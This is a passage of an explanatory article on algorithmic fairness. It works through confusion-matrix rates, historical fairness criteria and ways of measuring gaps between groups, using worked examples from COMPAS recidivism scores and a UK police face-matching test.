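However, the finding about white defendants no longer holds after Barenstein's correction of the data, which removes 998 surplus recidivists. The corrected file has 679 flagged white defendants and 644 with a new arrest, so their quotient rises from 0.88 to 1.05, and false positives (349) outnumber false negatives (314). The quotient for black defendants rises from 1.14 to 1.32. In the corrected data, the tool therefore overpredicts for both groups, and more for black defendants.

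The quotient also depends heavily on the threshold. For all 7,214 defendants in the original file, it is 1.02 if medium and high scores count as positive, so the tool appears to predict about the right number of arrests. If only high scores count, the quotient falls to 0.43, and the tool appears to miss more than half of the arrests.

### Three numbers describe a group

The table has 13 rows, but within each group only three of the figures are independent. Downey makes the point with shares: the four cells have to add up to 100%, so three values determine the matrix. The base rate, TPR and FPR are a convenient choice. Write b for the base rate, t for TPR and f for FPR. The share of the group in each cell is then

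TP/n = bt

FN/n = b(1 − t)

FP/n = (1 − b)f

TN/n = (1 − b)(1 − f)

The first line, for instance, takes the share of people who are actually positive and multiplies it by the share of those whom the tool flags. Every other rate follows by putting these shares into its formula. For PPV, dividing the top and bottom of TP/(TP + FP) by n gives

PPV = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

For black defendants, bt is 0.3704 and (1 − b)f is 0.2178, so PPV is 0.3704/0.5882, or 63.0%, the same as from the counts. The others work in the same way:

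NPV = (1 − b)(1 − f) / ((1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − t))

selection rate = bt + (1 − b)f

accuracy = bt + (1 − b)(1 − f)

FP/FN = (1 − b)f / (b(1 − t))

Converting counts to rates discards only the group's size. A TPR of 72% could come from 72 people out of 100 or 1,369 out of 1,901, and the sampling error is much larger in the first case.

Other sets of three rates also work, as long as none of them repeats another (TPR and FNR count as one). Downey also rebuilds the matrix from the base rate, PPV and NPV. Those three can't take every combination of values, because the base rate is an average of PPV and FOR (1 − NPV), weighted by how many people get each prediction, and so must lie between them. Given COMPAS's PPV and NPV for all defendants, the base rate must be between 31.2% and 61.4%. The base rate, TPR and FPR can take any combination of values.

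### How PPV moves with the base rate

PPV depends on the base rate b, so two groups with the same TPR and FPR can have different predictive values. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* shows this with invented parole figures, where failing on parole is the positive class. The table for men is the same as the table for women, except that the counts of actual positives are doubled.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Base rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
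|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Men | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 67% | 60% | 40% | 75% | 43% |

TPR is unchanged because doubling both TP and FN keeps their ratio the same, and FPR uses neither count. PPV rises because the 200 false positives are now among 800 flagged people instead of 500. NPV falls because the people predicted to succeed now include twice as many false negatives. A parole board would be right to trust a prediction of failure more for the men and a prediction of success more for the women, even though both error rates are the same for the two groups.

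Barenstein's correction provides a test of the formula on real data. It lowered the base rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. With the new base rate and the original TPR and FPR of 62.6% and 32.3%, the formula gives a predicted PPV of 52.4%, down from the original 61.4%. The PPV calculated from the corrected counts, 1,412/2,694, is also 52.4%.

Downey held the same two error rates fixed and varied the base rate from 20% to 70%. Under the formula, this raises PPV from 33% to 82% and lowers NPV from 88% to 44%. If the tool had these error rates for both races, its PPV would be 67% for black defendants and 56% for white defendants at their actual base rates. The actual gap in PPV is only 4 points because the tool has a higher FPR for black defendants, which lowers their PPV.

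Another way to write the formula separates the two influences. Divide the number of people flagged correctly by the number flagged wrongly, and the result is

TP/FP = b/(1 − b) × t/f

The first factor is the odds of being positive before anyone looks at the score. The second, TPR/FPR, is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag raises those odds. ProPublica calculated it as 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than black defendants.

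ProPublica's own table contradicts that conclusion. A flag raises the odds more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point. The odds go from 0.65 to 1.45 (0.65 × 2.23) for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 (1.06 × 1.61) for black defendants. These final odds correspond to the PPVs of 59.1% and 63.0%.

#### When TPR and FPR do not stay put

TPR and FPR can still change a lot if the base rate changes because the group contains different kinds of people. They stayed the same in the parole example because the additional men who failed on parole had the same mix of predictions as the others who failed. The same was very nearly true of the surplus recidivists in the COMPAS file.

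*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) borrows an example of this from Grant. Professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10% chance. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has the reverse. Suppose a tool flags every professional and no amateurs:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Base rate | FPR | FNR | PPV | NPV |
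|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 83% | 53% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Group 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 17% | 1% | 53% | 90% | 90% |

Here the predictive values stay the same while the error rates change by more than 50 points. The tool treats professionals the same way in both groups. The error rates change because group 1 has very few people who don't reoffend, and most of them are professionals.

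The review goes too far in taking this as support for the view that measures based on the confusion matrix require equal base rates. In the parole example, the base rates are 50% and 67%, yet the groups have equal FPR and equal FNR. A difference in base rates does not force any single rate to differ. The effect on a rate depends on whether the groups differ only in their share of positives or also in what their positives and negatives are like.

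### Confused denominators

Mistakes about denominators appear in reference works, software documentation, and the reporting that started the COMPAS dispute. Writers can easily give one rate the definition of another, because the term "false positive" suggests a numerator but doesn't specify the denominator.

As of June 2026, section 1.2 of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of wrong positive predictions "out of the total number of people predicted to have the trait", which is the definition of the false discovery rate (FDR). With this definition, the COMPAS figures would be 37.0% for black defendants and 40.9% for white defendants, reversing the disparity that ProPublica complained about. The conflict that the entry goes on to explain would also disappear for false positives. FDR is 1 minus PPV, so equal "false positive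 rates" would amount to the equal predictive values that Northpointe was defending. The entry's earlier account of the dispute correctly compares black and white people who did not reoffend.

ProPublica made the same mistake in its reply to Northpointe. It correctly reported that 805 of the 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest had higher-risk scores. But in the next paragraph it wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", and gave 23% for white defendants. The 805 were 37% of the 2,174 black defendants in the higher-risk category. ProPublica also described 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk", when the tool had put only 854 in that category.

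Northpointe had already accused ProPublica of presenting "model errors" (FPR and FNR) as "target population errors" (FDR and FOR). ProPublica answered "Not so" in its technical response, and its methodology page does word the two error rates correctly. But the accusation would have been fair if it had been about the sentences in that response.

The company Holistic AI has an error in the documentation for its bias-measurement software library. As of June 2026, the page *Binary Classification* describes a group's "success rate" as the number of positive outcomes divided by all outcomes in the group, which sounds like the selection rate, but gives the formula as TP/(TP + FP), which is PPV. The page then uses this success rate to define disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates, and gives an acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2.

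On the COMPAS counts, dividing the black rate by the white rate gives 1.06 with the printed formula, well within the range, but 1.69 with the selection rate, far outside it. The function in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.metrics._classification* correctly computes the selection rate by dividing the number of positive predictions by the size of the group. The error therefore affects people who copy the printed formula into a spreadsheet but not those who run the library.

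Oracle's *Fairness*, the documentation for another library, correctly divides positive predictions by all predictions but misleadingly gives "Base Rate" as another name for the result. In most of the literature, the base rate is calculated from actual outcomes. For black defendants in Broward County, the rate of positive predictions is 58.8% and the base rate is 51.4%.

Using the same letter for different counts can also cause errors. In the documentation for AIF360, IBM's Fairness 360 toolkit, N is the number of actual negatives, and the formulas are all correct, including FPR = FP/N. Kim and colleagues use N for the total number of people. Anyone who puts their N into the AIF360 formula will get a false positive rate of 21.8% for black defendants instead of 44.8%.

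Ordinary English is often no clearer. ProPublica reports on its methodology page that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". The 61% is PPV, but many readers would take it to be TPR (the share of reoffenders the tool identified) or accuracy (the share of all predictions that were right). TPR was 62.6% and accuracy 65.4%, so either misreading is off by only a few percentage points. For black defendants alone, mistaking PPV for TPR would give 63% when the TPR was 72%.

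The same page gives the "predictive accuracy" of the score as 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants. These figures are concordance, the share of pairs of defendants in which the score correctly ranks who is the greater risk. Concordance is a legitimate statistic, but it cannot be calculated from the four counts and is not comparable with the accuracies of 67.0% and 63.8% in the table above.

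The easiest safeguard is to print the fraction beside the percentage and describe the people in its denominator, as in "805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest (44.8%)". When a source gives only a percentage, multiplying it by each possible total usually shows which total it is based on. The 45% in the ProPublica reply, for example, cannot be a share of the 2,174 flagged black defendants, because that would be about 978 people and there were only 805 false positives.

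## Which rates each fairness criterion compares

A fairness criterion requires one or more rates to be equal across groups. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS because they chose different rates. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) breaks each criterion into three choices: which groups to compare, which part of the population to look at, and what should be equal within that part. A lender comparing women and men can look at approval rates among all applicants, approval rates among applicants who would repay, or repayment rates among approved applicants. Most of the criteria below are versions of these comparisons.

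### Origins in test fairness

Many of the criteria are decades older than the machine-learning literature. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money, researchers began to ask how to tell whether an entrance or employment test was unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed. In that research, the test score corresponds to the risk score, the pass mark to the threshold, and later success in the job or at college to the positive class.

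In 1966, T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if a single prediction line for all students consistently predicted too high or too low a result for one group. She found little evidence of such bias in the SAT, the American college entrance test, at the three colleges she studied. Robert Thorndike and others objected in 1971 that she had overlooked the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when base rates differ between groups. Thorndike proposed comparing the share of each group that passes the test with the share that would succeed.

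Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in a 1972 report and a 1973 article. Robert Linn described equal PPV in 1973 without recommending it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added the matching conditions for people who fail the test or would fail at the job. This research then largely stopped because the criteria conflicted and nobody could show which one to prefer.

From 2016 on, machine-learning researchers restated several of the criteria, mostly under new names. Around the same time, the criminologist Richard Berk and his colleagues added overall accuracy equality and treatment equality.

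| Criterion | What must be equal | Other names | Early statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP)/n | Demographic parity, equal acceptance rates, independence | Darlington, 1971 |
| Equal opportunity | TP/(TP + FN) | Conditional probability model | Cole, 1972–73 |
| Predictive equality | FP/(FP + TN) | False positive rate parity, equal mis-opportunity | Petersen and Novick, 1976 |
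| Equalized odds | TP/(TP + FN) and FP/(FP + TN) | Error rate balance, separation, conditional procedure accuracy equality | Petersen and Novick, 1976 |
| Predictive parity | TP/(TP + FP) | Equal probability model | Linn, 1973 |
| Predictive parity with equal NPV | TP/(TP + FP) and TN/(TN + FN) | Sufficiency, conditional use accuracy equality | Petersen and Novick, 1976 |
| Overall accuracy equality | (TP + TN)/n | Accuracy parity | Berk, 2016 |
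| Treatment equality | FP/FN | None in common use | Berk and colleagues, 2017 |
| Thorndike's criterion | (TP + FP)/(TP + FN) | Constant ratio model | Thorndike, 1971 |
| Equal confusion fairness | TP/n, FP/n, FN/n and TN/n | None in common use | Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022 |

Researchers use some of these criteria far more than others. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* found 21 studies from January 2023 to early March 2024 that measured the fairness of a machine-learning model. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten used statistical parity and eight used equalized odds. Only a few used predictive parity, and none used treatment equality or Thorndike's criterion.

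### Statistical parity

Statistical parity requires every group to have the same selection rate. In 1971 Richard Darlington mentioned a version of it, zero correlation between group and test score, as a "starkly simple" option, but did not pursue it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists five other names for it, including "group fairness", which most authors use for the whole family of measures.

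One reason to require equal selection rates is that the requirement covers indirect discrimination. Dwork and colleagues point out that it neutralises features that reveal a person's group, since only the resulting selection rates count. Hertweck and Heitz argue on moral grounds that equal selection rates can correct for differences in qualifications caused by injustice, for example when boys get more encouragement to study science than equally talented girls. They add that the correction must not harm the disadvantaged group, as it could in decisions about medical treatment.

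Whether these reasons apply depends on the decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to hiring and college admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* gives the example of a court that might jail women who pose no danger so that it releases the same proportion of women and men.

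The best-known objection is that the criterion doesn't depend on which members of each group are selected. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 30 in each group are qualified. It hires 20 qualified people from group A and 20 people at random from group B, of whom about 6 will be qualified. Both selection rates are 20%, but in the firm's records, people from group B will soon appear to do badly in the job. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that an employer could create one deliberately.

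*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) attributes the problem to careless or malicious selection and argues that choosing the most useful rule among those that satisfy parity avoids it. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that, for courts deciding whom to detain before trial, this rule detains the same proportion of each group, starting with the people at highest risk. The firm could likewise hire the 20 most promising applicants from each group. This works only if the firm can recognise promising applicants in both groups, and Hardt and colleagues note that lopsided selection can arise without malice when there is little training data about one group.

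They also object that statistical parity rules out even a classifier that makes no mistakes if base rates differ. This objection is harder to answer. Someone who accepts the argument from past injustice may tolerate this result, but the argument has to be made for each case.

An easy way to achieve parity is to rank people within their own group and apply the same cut-off to every group's ranks. The US Employment Service began adjusting test scores this way in 1981. The practice became known as race-norming, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a machine-learning method that adjusts risk scores in much the same way.

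A milder version, conditional statistical parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the number of previous convictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives it from an egalitarian aim by assuming that a person's benefit depends only on the decision, not on their group or actual outcome. Deciding what counts as legitimate is difficult. Hertweck and Heitz imagine bank clerks who are more lenient about men's repayment deadlines. A woman with the same credit history as a man is then the better borrower, so approving both at the same rate puts women at a disadvantage.

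### Equal opportunity

Cole argues in *Bias in Selection* that applicants who would succeed if selected deserve a guarantee of fairness, so their chance of selection should not depend on their group. If a college admits 80% of the majority applicants who would succeed, it should set the pass mark for minority applicants so that it also admits 80% of those who would succeed.

Hardt and colleagues gave the same criterion its current name in 2016, apparently unaware that Cole had called hers the "equal opportunity model". In their loan example, people who would repay a loan should have an equal opportunity to get one. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion but can violate statistical parity.

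(Credit for the idea varies. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a 1978 report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, attributes it to Darlington. Cole notes that her model satisfies one of the correlation formulas that Darlington had listed and then rejected, and says that she offers an entirely different rationale for it.)

Cole acknowledges that her model treats all successes alike, so an outstanding student counts the same as one who barely graduates. She argues that this is reasonable when an institution rewards everyone who reaches a minimum standard with a degree or continued employment.

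A more serious limitation is that the criterion does not constrain how the classifier treats people who are actually negative. The lender in the earlier example satisfied the criterion with repayment as the positive class, yet turned away a much larger share of future defaulters in one group than in the other. Hardt and colleagues accept that the criterion is weaker than equalized odds, but see this as an advantage because it can allow more accurate predictions.

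The name "equal opportunity" can also mislead when the positive class is an unwelcome outcome. Hardt and colleagues intended the criterion for people with the "advantaged" outcome. When reoffending is the positive class, *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* therefore applies the name to people who do not reoffend, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Software may instead apply the name to whichever class is coded as positive. The package presented in *fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) compares false negative rates for "equal opportunity", and the positive class in its example is death within 28 days of hospital admission.

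### Predictive equality and equalized odds

Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates across groups. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered the equivalent condition of equal true negative rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the modern name. For bail decisions, it means that among defendants who would not commit a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share of each race.

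Chouldechova shows why this matters to those defendants. Suppose a high-risk label leads to a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between black and white defendants is

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If a high-risk label adds six months to time served, the 21-percentage-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates means that black defendants who do not reoffend serve about 1.3 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend.

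Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that satisfying the criterion with the least harm to public safety generally requires a separate threshold for each race. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. Two people with the same risk would then be treated differently because of their race. One could reply, using Chouldechova's formula, that a single threshold also does harm, to people who would never have reoffended. Neither argument shows that the other concern is unimportant.

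Equal overall rates can hide differences within subgroups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, points out that two races can have the same overall false positive rate but different rates among defendants with similar criminal records. Someone therefore has to decide how finely to divide the groups before comparing their rates.

Equalized odds combines predictive equality with equal opportunity. The prediction may be related to a person's group only to the extent that the actual outcome is. Hardt and colleagues see two advantages: a model that works well only for the majority fails the criterion, and the burden of uncertainty moves from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about everyone.

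Petersen and Novick had dismissed the same pair of conditions in 1976 because they believed it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this belief was wrong. The invented parole figures in the previous section are a counterexample.

A fairer complaint about equalized odds is that a worthless predictor can satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can do so by ignoring all information about a person. They therefore treat the criterion as a constraint and look for the predictor with the smallest expected loss among those that meet it.

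### Predictive parity

Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. The usual reason is that a decision-maker can then give a positive prediction the same weight for everyone. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that this criterion tends to matter more to decision-makers, while equal error rates may matter more to applicants, especially if applicants can change their own outcomes. For example, a student deciding whether to work for a qualification has reason to care how likely applicants who have it are to be accepted.

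The 1978 aviation report credits equal PPV to Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass, but their 1971 proposal was slightly different. It required applicants exactly at the pass mark to have the same chance of success in every group, such as 70%. PPV is the average chance of success among everyone above the pass mark. If most selected applicants have a 95% chance in one group and a 75% chance in the other, PPV will differ even though applicants at the pass mark have the same chance of success in both groups.

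A score can be calibrated within groups and still violate predictive parity for the same reason, as Chouldechova notes. For example, a calibrated score might give every flagged person a risk of either 50% or 90%. If nine in ten of the flagged people in group A have the higher score, the group's PPV is 86%. If only one in ten do in group B, its PPV is 54%. By contrast, if a score satisfies equalized odds, so does every classifier made by applying a single threshold to that score.

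Cole's main objection to the proposal of Einhorn and Bass also applies to predictive parity: it can penalise a group simply because the test predicts badly for its members. Suppose that 50 out of 100 applicants in each group could succeed, and the test is much less informative for group B:

| | Selected | Selected and would succeed | Rejected | Rejected but would succeed | PPV | TPR | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
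| Group A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 10 | 8 | 90 | 42 | 80% | 16% | 53% |

The employer gets equally good recruits from both groups, but a capable applicant from group B is only a fifth as likely to be hired as one from group A. The joint form, which also requires equal NPV, would expose the problem here, because rejections are wrong far more often in group B.

The names are easy to confuse. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* uses "predictive parity" for the joint form, and some authors use it for calibration. "Predictive equality" has a similar name but compares false positive rates. COMPAS nearly satisfies predictive parity but is far from satisfying predictive equality.

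### Overall accuracy and treatment equality

Overall accuracy equality requires the share of correct predictions to be the same in each group. It counts false positives and false negatives equally, but *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* suggests weighting them by how serious they are. With equal weights, COMPAS makes 36.2 errors per 100 black defendants and 33.0 per 100 white defendants. If a false negative counts as two errors, the totals are 50.6 and 51.8, so COMPAS performs slightly worse for white defendants instead.

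Treatment equality requires the ratio of false positives to false negatives, FP/FN, to be the same across groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* introduced the name because policymakers can adjust this ratio, and treating one kind of mistake as more serious for men than for women means treating them differently, even if the purpose is to make some other rate equal.

The parole example shows how the lever works. Suppose that a revised tool catches 200 more of the men who will fail on parole and changes nothing else:

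| | TP | FN | FP | TN | FP/FN | FNR | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Men, original tool | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 0.5 | 40% | 43% |
| Men, revised tool | 800 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 1 | 20% | 60% |

The revised tool satisfies treatment equality and makes predictions of success equally reliable for both sexes, but it no longer has equal false negative rates.

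The main argument against the FP/FN criterion is that the original tool failed it only because the groups' base rates differ. Comparing FPR/FNR instead would remove that effect. For COMPAS, this widens the gap. FPR/FNR is 1.60 for black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, compared with 1.51 and 0.76 for FP/FN.

### Thorndike's criterion

Thorndike wanted each group's share of selections to match its share of potential successes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 65 jobs, and 50 from group A and 80 from group B would succeed if hired. Under his criterion, the employer should hire 25 people from A and 40 from B, so that the number hired from each group is half the number who would succeed.

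Cole considered this closer to the applicant's point of view than earlier models, since it stops an employer from favouring a group merely because the test predicts better for it. The 1978 aviation report, which inverts the fraction, adds that people are unlikely to see such a procedure as unfair. Any difference in selection rates matches a difference in success rates.

The criterion's weakness is that it counts everyone selected, including people who would fail. The employer could satisfy it by choosing 25 people from A who will all fail and 40 from B who will all succeed. Cole presented her model as a refinement of Thorndike's, and it fixes this weakness by counting only selected people who would succeed.

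The criterion has an interesting position between two others, because

(TP + FP)/(TP + FN) = TPR/PPV

A tool with equal TPR and equal PPV across groups therefore always satisfies this criterion, but a tool with neither can also satisfy it if the differences in the two rates offset each other.

Darlington had found a similar relationship in 1971 by expressing the criteria as correlations. If actual outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group and 0.5 with test score, Cleary's criterion allows a correlation between group and score of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Thorndike's allows 0.2. A criterion resembling equalized odds allows 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and statistical parity allows none. If the test predicted perfectly, all except statistical parity would allow 0.2. Darlington called Thorndike's criterion a compromise and warned that it might satisfy nobody.

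Hutchinson and Mitchell generalise the compromise to

(TP + λ₁FP)/(TP + λ₂FN)

With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the formula gives TPR, and with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, it gives 1/PPV. Setting both to 1 gives Thorndike's ratio, and values in between give other compromises. The formula is offered as a way to explore the options, and no particular one is recommended.

### Equal confusion fairness

*Equal Confusion Fairness* proposes comparing whole confusion matrices. Each cell must contain the same share of every group. For COMPAS the shares are:

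| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 37.0% | 21.8% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| White defendants | 20.6% | 14.2% | 18.8% | 46.4% |

Requiring groups to have equal shares of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives is meant to prevent cherry-picking. With dozens of measures available, a company can usually find one that its product passes. If the four shares are equal across groups, every rate calculated from them is equal too.

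The test also requires equal base rates across groups, since the base rate is the sum of the TP and FN shares. When base rates differ, no classifier can pass, however good it is. The paper acknowledges that its approach is strict and recommends that practitioners come as close to passing as they can and, after a failed test, check which cells and groups are responsible. That check would help, but some of the difference it finds may be impossible to remove by changing the classifier.

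### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sorts most group criteria into three families. In the formulas, the symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar again means "given":

- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ A: knowing a person's group tells you nothing about their prediction.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y: once you know the actual outcome, the group tells you nothing more about the prediction.
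- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ: once you know the prediction, the group tells you nothing more about the actual outcome.

For a binary classifier, independence is statistical parity, separation is equalized odds, and sufficiency is equal PPV together with equal NPV. Equal opportunity and predictive equality are each half of separation, and predictive parity is half of sufficiency. Swapping Y and Ŷ turns separation into sufficiency. (In one place Hutchinson and Mitchell give "sufficiency" as a name for equalized odds, but this is a slip, and their table has it right.)

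Several criteria do not fit into just one of the three families. Accuracy is an average of TPR and TNR weighted by the base rate, so equal accuracy is not a statement of independence. Treatment equality is not one either, and Smith and colleagues list both under "other criteria". Hutchinson and Mitchell found no family for Thorndike's criterion. Equal confusion fairness implies all three families and is stricter than any of them.

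The hospital example from Smith and colleagues shows how a model can do well in one family and badly in the others. It predicts which patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days:

| | Women | Men | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17% | 8% | Independence |
| FNR | 38% | 62% | Separation |
| FPR | 8% | 3% | Separation |
| PPV | 62% | 66% | Sufficiency |
| NPV | 92% | 90% | Sufficiency |
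| Accuracy | 87% | 88% | Other |
| FN/FP | 1.03 | 3.24 | Other |

The predictions are about equally reliable for both sexes, but the model misses a much larger share of deaths among men than among women. "Other" is not a family in the same sense, since its two measures give completely different results.

### Three test predictors

The criteria are easier to understand when applied to predictors whose quality is obvious. In this example, groups A and B have 100 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. One predictor is always right, another labels everyone positive, and the third labels each person by a fair coin toss. The counts for the coin toss are averages over many repetitions.

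| Predictor | Group | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Perfect | B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Everyone positive | A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone positive | B | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Coin | B | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 |

Here are the results, with the values for A and B in brackets:

| Criterion | Perfect | Everyone positive | Coin |
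|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Fails (50%, 30%) | Passes (100%, 100%) | Passes (50%, 50%) |
| Equal opportunity | Passes (100%, 100%) | Passes (100%, 100%) | Passes (50%, 50%) |
| Predictive equality | Passes (0%, 0%) | Passes (100%, 100%) | Passes (50%, 50%) |
| Equalized odds | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Predictive parity | Passes (100%, 100%) | Fails (50%, 30%) | Fails (50%, 30%) |
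| Predictive parity with equal NPV | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Overall accuracy equality | Passes (100%, 100%) | Fails (50%, 30%) | Passes (50%, 50%) |
| Treatment equality | Undefined (0/0, 0/0) | Undefined (50/0, 70/0) | Fails (1, 2.33) |
| Thorndike's criterion | Passes (1, 1) | Fails (2, 3.33) | Fails (1, 1.67) |
| Equal confusion fairness | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Of the three predictors, only the useful one violates statistical parity, while all three satisfy equalized odds. The coin's predictions don't depend on anything about a person, including their group and actual outcome, so its error rates are the same in every group.

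The coin is equally accurate in both groups only because it comes up positive half the time. If it came up positive 30% of the time, its accuracy would be 50% in group A and 58% in group B, which has a larger share of actual negatives. It would still satisfy statistical parity and equalized odds.

Predictive parity and Thorndike's criterion seem to do best only because the base rates differ, which makes them reject every predictor except the perfect one. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* applies similar predictors to 500 men and 50 women, with an 80% base rate of failure in each group. Predicting failure for everyone is then right 80% of the time for both sexes, and so are the positive predictions of a coin that comes up positive 30% of the time. With equal base rates, the coin passes every criterion in the table, including equal confusion fairness.

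## Measuring the size of a gap between groups

Two groups' rates are almost never exactly equal, so an auditor has to decide how to measure the gap and how large a gap matters. COMPAS had a false positive rate of 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a difference of about 21 percentage points and a ratio of 1.91. Both measures suggest a large gap here, but in many other cases one suggests a large gap and the other a trivial one.

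### Differences and ratios

| Rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2 |
| 51% and 50% | 1 point | 1.02 |
| 60% and 30% | 30 points | 2 |

The difference between two groups' rates shows how many people the gap affects. If each group has 1,000 members, a gap of one percentage point affects ten people, whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 51% and 50%. The ratio of the rates shows how many times as likely the outcome is in one group as in the other. If one group is wrongly flagged at a rate of 2% and the other at 1%, members of the first group can fairly complain that they face twice the risk, even though the risk is small.

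Ratios also depend on whether the auditor reports success rates or error rates. If a system is right for 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of success rates is 1.01, which is close to parity. The error rates are 1% and 2%, so the second group's is double the first's. The difference is one percentage point for both kinds of rate. A vendor who wants the gap to look small can therefore quote the ratio of success rates, and a critic can quote the ratio of error rates from the same data.

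With the odds ratio, the size of the gap is the same whichever of the two outcomes is counted. The ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, so for rates of 2% and 1% it is (2/98)/(1/99), or 2.02. Counting the opposite outcome changes the rates to 98% and 99%, and the odds ratio becomes the reciprocal, 1/2.02. However, readers tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. For COMPAS's false positives the odds ratio is 2.65, but black defendants without a new arrest were 1.91 times as likely as white defendants without one to be flagged.

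The order of division also matters if the ends of the acceptable range are not reciprocals, as with the range of 0.8 to 1.2 in Holistic AI's documentation. Rates of 61% and 50% give a ratio of either 1.22, which is outside that range, or 0.82, which is inside it. With a range of 0.8 to 1.25, the result would be the same in either order.

### A test of police face matching

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains a real case in which the two measures move in opposite directions. The laboratory tested the software that British police were using to search the Police National Database for unknown faces. The software reports a match only if the similarity score is above a threshold. The laboratory searched about 180,000 images for the faces of 401 volunteers. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer's own picture was not among the images, so any match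 was false. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that produced at least one match.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black minus white | Black divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | Undefined |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | About 140 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 39.4 points | 4.4 |

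As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio between black and white subjects shrinks from about 140 to 4.4, while the difference grows from 5.5 points to 39.4. Judged by the ratio alone, lowering the threshold makes the software fairer. That is hard to accept when half of all searches for black subjects now produce a false match. (The figure of 140 is also very shaky, because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself.)

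Reporting the complement would make the gap at 0.80 look very small. The software correctly found nobody in 99.96% of searches for white subjects and 94.5% of searches for black subjects, a ratio of 0.95.

At 0.90 there were no false matches, but when the right picture was in the database, the software found it for 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of black subjects. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.89. The miss rates for black and Asian subjects are 13.1% and 2.1%, so the software missed black subjects about six times as often.

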